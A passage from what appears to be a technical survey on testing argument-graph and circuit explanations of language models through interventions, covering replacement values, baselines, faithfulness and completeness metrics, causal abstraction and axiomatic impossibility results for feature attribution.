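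The result for D shows that an edge is missing but not where it belongs. D might affect the topic directly or through one of the other heads. To find out, one can change D again while holding A, B and C at their normal outputs. If the topic still falls to 2.6, D needs its own edge to the topic. If it stays at 3.0, D works through the other heads.

Gao and Gao used this technique on Qwen3-4B. They replaced the outputs of twenty readers with the outputs from a prompt in which one example sentence belonged to the other class, and the margin fell by 1.08. When they also held the inputs to the late attention heads at their normal values, the margin fell by 0.81, and when they held the inputs to the late MLP layers as well, it fell by 0.39. So about a quarter of the readers' effect passed through the late heads, two fifths passed through the late MLP layers, and the rest went straight to the logits.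 An argument graph of this circuit that connected the readers only to the late heads would leave out most of their influence.

### Choosing a replacement value

Whether a head is labeled as supporting or attacking the answer can depend on the value that replaces its output when it is removed. Suppose a head adds 2 to the topic on one prompt but averages 3 on similar prompts. Setting its output to zero lowers the topic by 2, while replacing it with the average raises the topic by 1. The head therefore supports the answer relative to zero and attacks it relative to the average. The label has to use the same neutral value as the intervention, or the test will show a violation caused only by mismatched definitions.

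*FlyHack* (2026) studies a visual model constrained by a connectome (a map of a brain's wiring) and treats zero, average and counterfactual replacement as separate causal questions. It found that attribution methods ranked the important connections highly whichever replacement they assumed, but that the effect sizes were meaningful only for the replacement each method was built for.

A poor replacement can also make the whole test uninformative. Gao and Gao kept the heads they had identified at the final position of the prompt and replaced all the others there. On prompts with rare words as labels, where the normal margin is about 1.1, they found:

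| Value given to the other heads | Identified heads kept | Random heads kept | No heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ordinary text | −0.79 | −0.83 | −0.82 |
| Output on a matched prompt | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

When the averages came from ordinary text, the identified heads looked useless, but so did every alternative. Those averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than averages from the task's own prompts, and replacing about a thousand heads with them moved the residual stream outside the range that later layers normally receive. When the averages came from matched task prompts, the identified heads did much better than random ones. (The second row includes twelve heads that a later search added.) Mixing prompts with different pairs of labels still shifted some results by up to 1, a mistake Gao and Gao made in their first version.

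Without the random heads, the first row would have looked like a refutation of the circuit.

### What chance and architecture already predict

The tolerance should be based on how far the margin moves under changes that ought to be harmless. Gao and Gao replaced an example sentence with another of the same class and length, which moved the margin by 0.08. Transferring activations from the altered prompt never moved it by more than 0.06. A tolerance of about 0.1 would be reasonable for their task.

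The same study shows that a tolerance can hide weak components with a large combined effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, none of the 288 heads checked individually moved the margin by more than 0.12, so almost every one would count as having no effect. Yet removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised the margin by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. Effects inside the tolerance should therefore count as undecided rather than as passes, and weak components need testing in groups.

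A high pass rate for monotonicity also means little without a baseline. Suppose a graph has eight supporters and two attackers. Shuffling the correct labels would still leave 6.8 of the ten right on average, and labelling every head a supporter would get eight right. A method that gets seven right therefore shows almost no ability to tell supporters from attackers. Reporting results for attackers separately helps, because they are usually the minority.

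Untrained networks provide a different baseline. Little computation follows the last layer's heads, so removing one of them tends to change a logit by roughly that head's direct contribution, whatever the weights are. If graphs of untrained networks pass nearly as many monotonicity tests as graphs of trained ones, most of the trained graphs' success comes from the architecture. One can also test a trained network's graph against an untrained network of the same shape, a test it should fail. To show why such checks matter, *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data.

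The baseline for directionality is a comparison between unlinked components and linked ones from the same layers, because intervening on a large enough group will almost certainly have some effect. In Qwen3-4B, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.39, but removing the same number of random heads also raised it by 0.22.

Some recent evaluations already compare predicted edges with real interventions. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) did so for the 40 strongest edges in each graph, across 300 conversations, and found substantial agreement that declined as conversations grew longer. Because this comparison tests only strong edges already in the graph, it can't reveal missing ones.

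### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of circuits

Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a task, have their own criteria. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines two of them with the same denominator:

faithfulness = (result with only the circuit intact − result with everything ablated) / (normal result − result with everything ablated)

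completeness = (result with only the circuit ablated − result with everything ablated) / (normal result − result with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes the two measurements as tests of sufficiency and necessity.

In the three-head example, suppose the result is 0 with everything ablated and 2.4 with only A, B and C intact. Faithfulness is then 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. Removing the three heads left 0.9, so completeness is 0.9/3.0 = 0.3. Relabelling C as a supporter would not change either score, because both depend only on which components are in the circuit. Monotonicity tests therefore add a check that these criteria lack, at least for graphs that label their edges.

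Completeness overlaps with the stability test, since both remove the whole circuit and examine what remains. The directionality test is more specific because it changes omitted components individually. If a graph omits one head that contributes +0.4 and another that contributes −0.4, their effects can cancel and leave faithfulness at 1, but changing either head alone would reveal the omission.

Gao and Gao found a real case in which the effects of omitted heads did not cancel out. After expanding their circuit to 189 heads, they replaced all the other heads at the final position, and the margin rose 1.26 above normal on prompts with rare words as labels. The omitted late heads had, on balance, been lowering the margin, so an argument graph of the same 189 heads would be missing attackers. The circuit is still clearly sufficient for the task, and Gao and Gao call it complete within the layers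 where the mechanism operates.

Necessity can be too easy to establish. *Query Circuits* reports that with a circuit removed, the rest of the model scored uniformly badly whichever method had found the circuit, even though the circuits differed in quality. Removing a few important connections was enough to break the model's performance in every case.

Minimality requires that a circuit contain nothing superfluous. None of the three axioms requires this, and under neutrality arguments of strength 0 have no effect, so a graph could include hundreds of irrelevant heads and still pass every test. A strict version of minimality, in which each head must be necessary on its own, would be hard to satisfy in Gao and Gao's models. The most important single head in Qwen3-4B had an effect of only 0.14, so no reader or brake was necessary on its own. Wang and colleagues' original criterion is more lenient,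 because a head can count as necessary once other heads have been removed, but Gao and Gao did not test it.

Passing these tests does not show that a graph is the only correct one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D", and varied how common the tokens were. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with common tokens also helped with rare ones and vice versa. A core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance in every model except the smallest. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use separate mechanisms for two cues, and the methods distinguished the two mechanisms.

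According to the same study, many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including connections that the circuit omits. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. The claims in an argument graph are about particular edges, so an experimenter has to test them by changing the signal along one edge and leaving the component's other connections alone.

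Researchers should also test a graph on prompts other than those used to build it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared GPT-2 circuits for variants of the Mary and John task. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. One circuit had a faithfulness of 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it, and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on a "letter" variant scored 0.42 on the same two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences.

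### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Geiger and colleagues, is a stricter test than checking the sign of an effect. In its basic experiment, the interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another prompt, and makes the corresponding swap in the simpler model. The simpler model is a good abstraction to the extent that the two models' results match.

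For example, suppose head B contributes +1.5 on the original prompt but −0.5 on another. Swapping in the second value should lower the topic's strength in the three-head graph from 3.0 to 1.0. If the real model's output falls only to 1.7, monotonicity holds but the graph is not an exact abstraction of the model.

If a graph predicts the result of every permitted swap and its formula is monotone, the network is also monotone over those swaps. The reverse doesn't follow, because a network can respond in the right direction while the graph predicts the wrong size for every effect. Monotonicity tests are therefore weaker. They are easier to pass when normalisation or self-repair distorts effect sizes, but less useful to a reader who wants to know how much a head matters.

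Makou and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether their different circuits did different things. Internal representations from runs with common tokens could replace those from runs with rare tokens, which is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than similar outputs.

### Descriptive accuracy

Argumentation researchers have also turned monotonicity into a requirement about models. Albini and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, define three forms of descriptive accuracy for explanations of classifiers that output probabilities:

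- **Naive:** for every feature in the explanation, at least one alternative value would change the probability of the predicted class.
- **Structural:** every edge in the explanation also exists in the model's own structure.
- **Dialectical:** changing a supporter to any other value lowers the probability of the prediction, and changing an attacker to any other value raises it.

They connect the dialectical form with the monotonicity axioms, and it is close to the intervention test proposed here. They measured how often explanations from SHAP and LIME violated it, along with versions of both methods that they had modified to follow the classifier's structure. On four datasets whose classifiers have intermediate variables, the shares of edges in violation were:

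| Dataset | SHAP | LIME | SHAP following the structure | LIME following the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 79% | 93% | 42% | 43% |
| Child (medical) | 75% | 91% | 21% | 21% |
| HELOC (credit) | 94% | 98% | 78% | 82% |
| Lending Club (loans) | 94% | 99% | 52% | 58% |

Violation rates were lower for simpler classifiers, at 16% to 17% on a dataset about space shuttle landings. These figures don't mean that most labels were backwards, because a feature also counts as a violation if it has no effect or if its alternative values have mixed effects. On the insurance data, 60% of LIME's edges failed even the naive requirement.

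Following the structure removed many but not all violations, so an explanation can use only real connections and still mislabel them. Albini and colleagues used Bayesian networks and chains of decision trees as classifiers and left neural networks for future work.

Their own method, DARX, avoids violations by construction. It tries every alternative value of a variable, calls the edge positive if all of them lower the probability, negative if all of them raise it, and otherwise leaves it out. The explanation accurately records those interventions, but this also means it can't fail a test based on them. DARX can also omit an important variable. Suppose a classifier gives a 60% chance that someone will go for a walk in mild weather, 20% in cold weather and 80% in warm weather. On a mild day, changing the weather could lower or raise the probability, so DARX omits the weather even though it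 may be the most important factor.

None of the three requirements rules out omissions, so even an empty explanation satisfies all of them. The directionality test would show that the weather is missing from the explanation, because changing the weather changes the prediction.

Albini and colleagues also asked people how they would expect a predicted probability to change when a new reason appeared in a diagram. Of 72 participants, 40 passed the attention checks, and they mostly answered that the probability would rise for a positive reason and fall for a negative one. This suggests that readers treat edges as predictions, so a wrong label can mislead them. But the positive reasons had green arrows marked with a plus and the negative ones had red arrows marked with a minus, so the expected answer was rather obvious.

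### When axioms conflict

*Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022) proposes ten axioms for explanations directly, without argument graphs. They apply to methods that explain in general why a classifier assigns a class. In one example, a college denies everyone who fails the entrance exam. It admits those who pass if they have applied before, have work experience or have a good grade average. Passing the exam is "core" to admission because every admitted applicant has passed. A good average is only "relevant", because it changes the outcome in some cases.

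The coreness axiom allows explanations to mention only core facts, while exhaustivity requires them to mention every relevant fact. They conflict because a good average is relevant but not core. Coreness also conflicts with two modest requirements, that an explainer always give an explanation and that it never give an empty one. No fact is core to being denied, because applicants can be denied whether they pass or fail the exam, so an explainer limited to core facts can give only an empty explanation or none.

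Amgoud and Ben-Naim show that one of the two conflicting sets of axioms describes explainers that give sufficient reasons, and the other describes explainers that give necessary reasons. Exhaustivity detects omissions among a classifier's features, much as the directionality test does among a graph's components.

Their ideal explainers examine every possible input. Explainers that use only a sample of inputs, such as LIME, violate some of the axioms, including one that prevents incorrect explanations. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, later introduced the first sample-based explainers that always give an explanation and whose explanations for different inputs never contradict each other. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves another impossibility theorem, this one about explanations of what would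 have changed a decision.

The quadratic energy model satisfies monotonicity, directionality and the versions of balance that allow incomparable sides, so these axioms are compatible. The more relevant concern is that a method can satisfy some axioms without telling users what they want to know.

### Axioms that do not predict interventions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies two axioms that SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy. Integrated Gradients adds up a feature's gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. Completeness requires the features' scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is the counterpart of efficiency in argument graphs and has nothing to do with circuits here. Linearity requires that if features do not interact, each gets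 the score it would get as the only feature.

Even when scores satisfy completeness, slightly increasing a feature with a positive score can raise or lower the output. For a model with a single feature *x*, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1, completeness requires the score of *x* to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The models *x* and 4*x* − 3*x*² both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so *x* has a score of 1 in both. But raising *x* slightly above 1 raises the output of the first model and lowers the output of the second.

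Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a feature can have the same score in two models that respond differently to small changes in it. This holds for any two responses, such as the output rising or falling, if the class of models is flexible enough, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are. A user who relies only on the score therefore can't be guaranteed to do better than guessing how the model responds. The theorem requires a baseline that extends beyond the small region of interest, which is normally the case.

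This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether the scores revealed which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

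Even when the strengths in an argument graph add up correctly, we still need to test what happens when something changes. The theorem doesn't apply to someone who can run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing so, and calculate how many runs it takes. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and we want to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five randomly chosen changes would detect such a feature at least 92% of the time. For ten features that may act together, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

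Tests on attention heads can require a lot of computation for the same reason. Removing ten heads one at a time takes ten interventions per prompt, while removing every combination of them, which may be necessary to find backup heads, takes 1,023.
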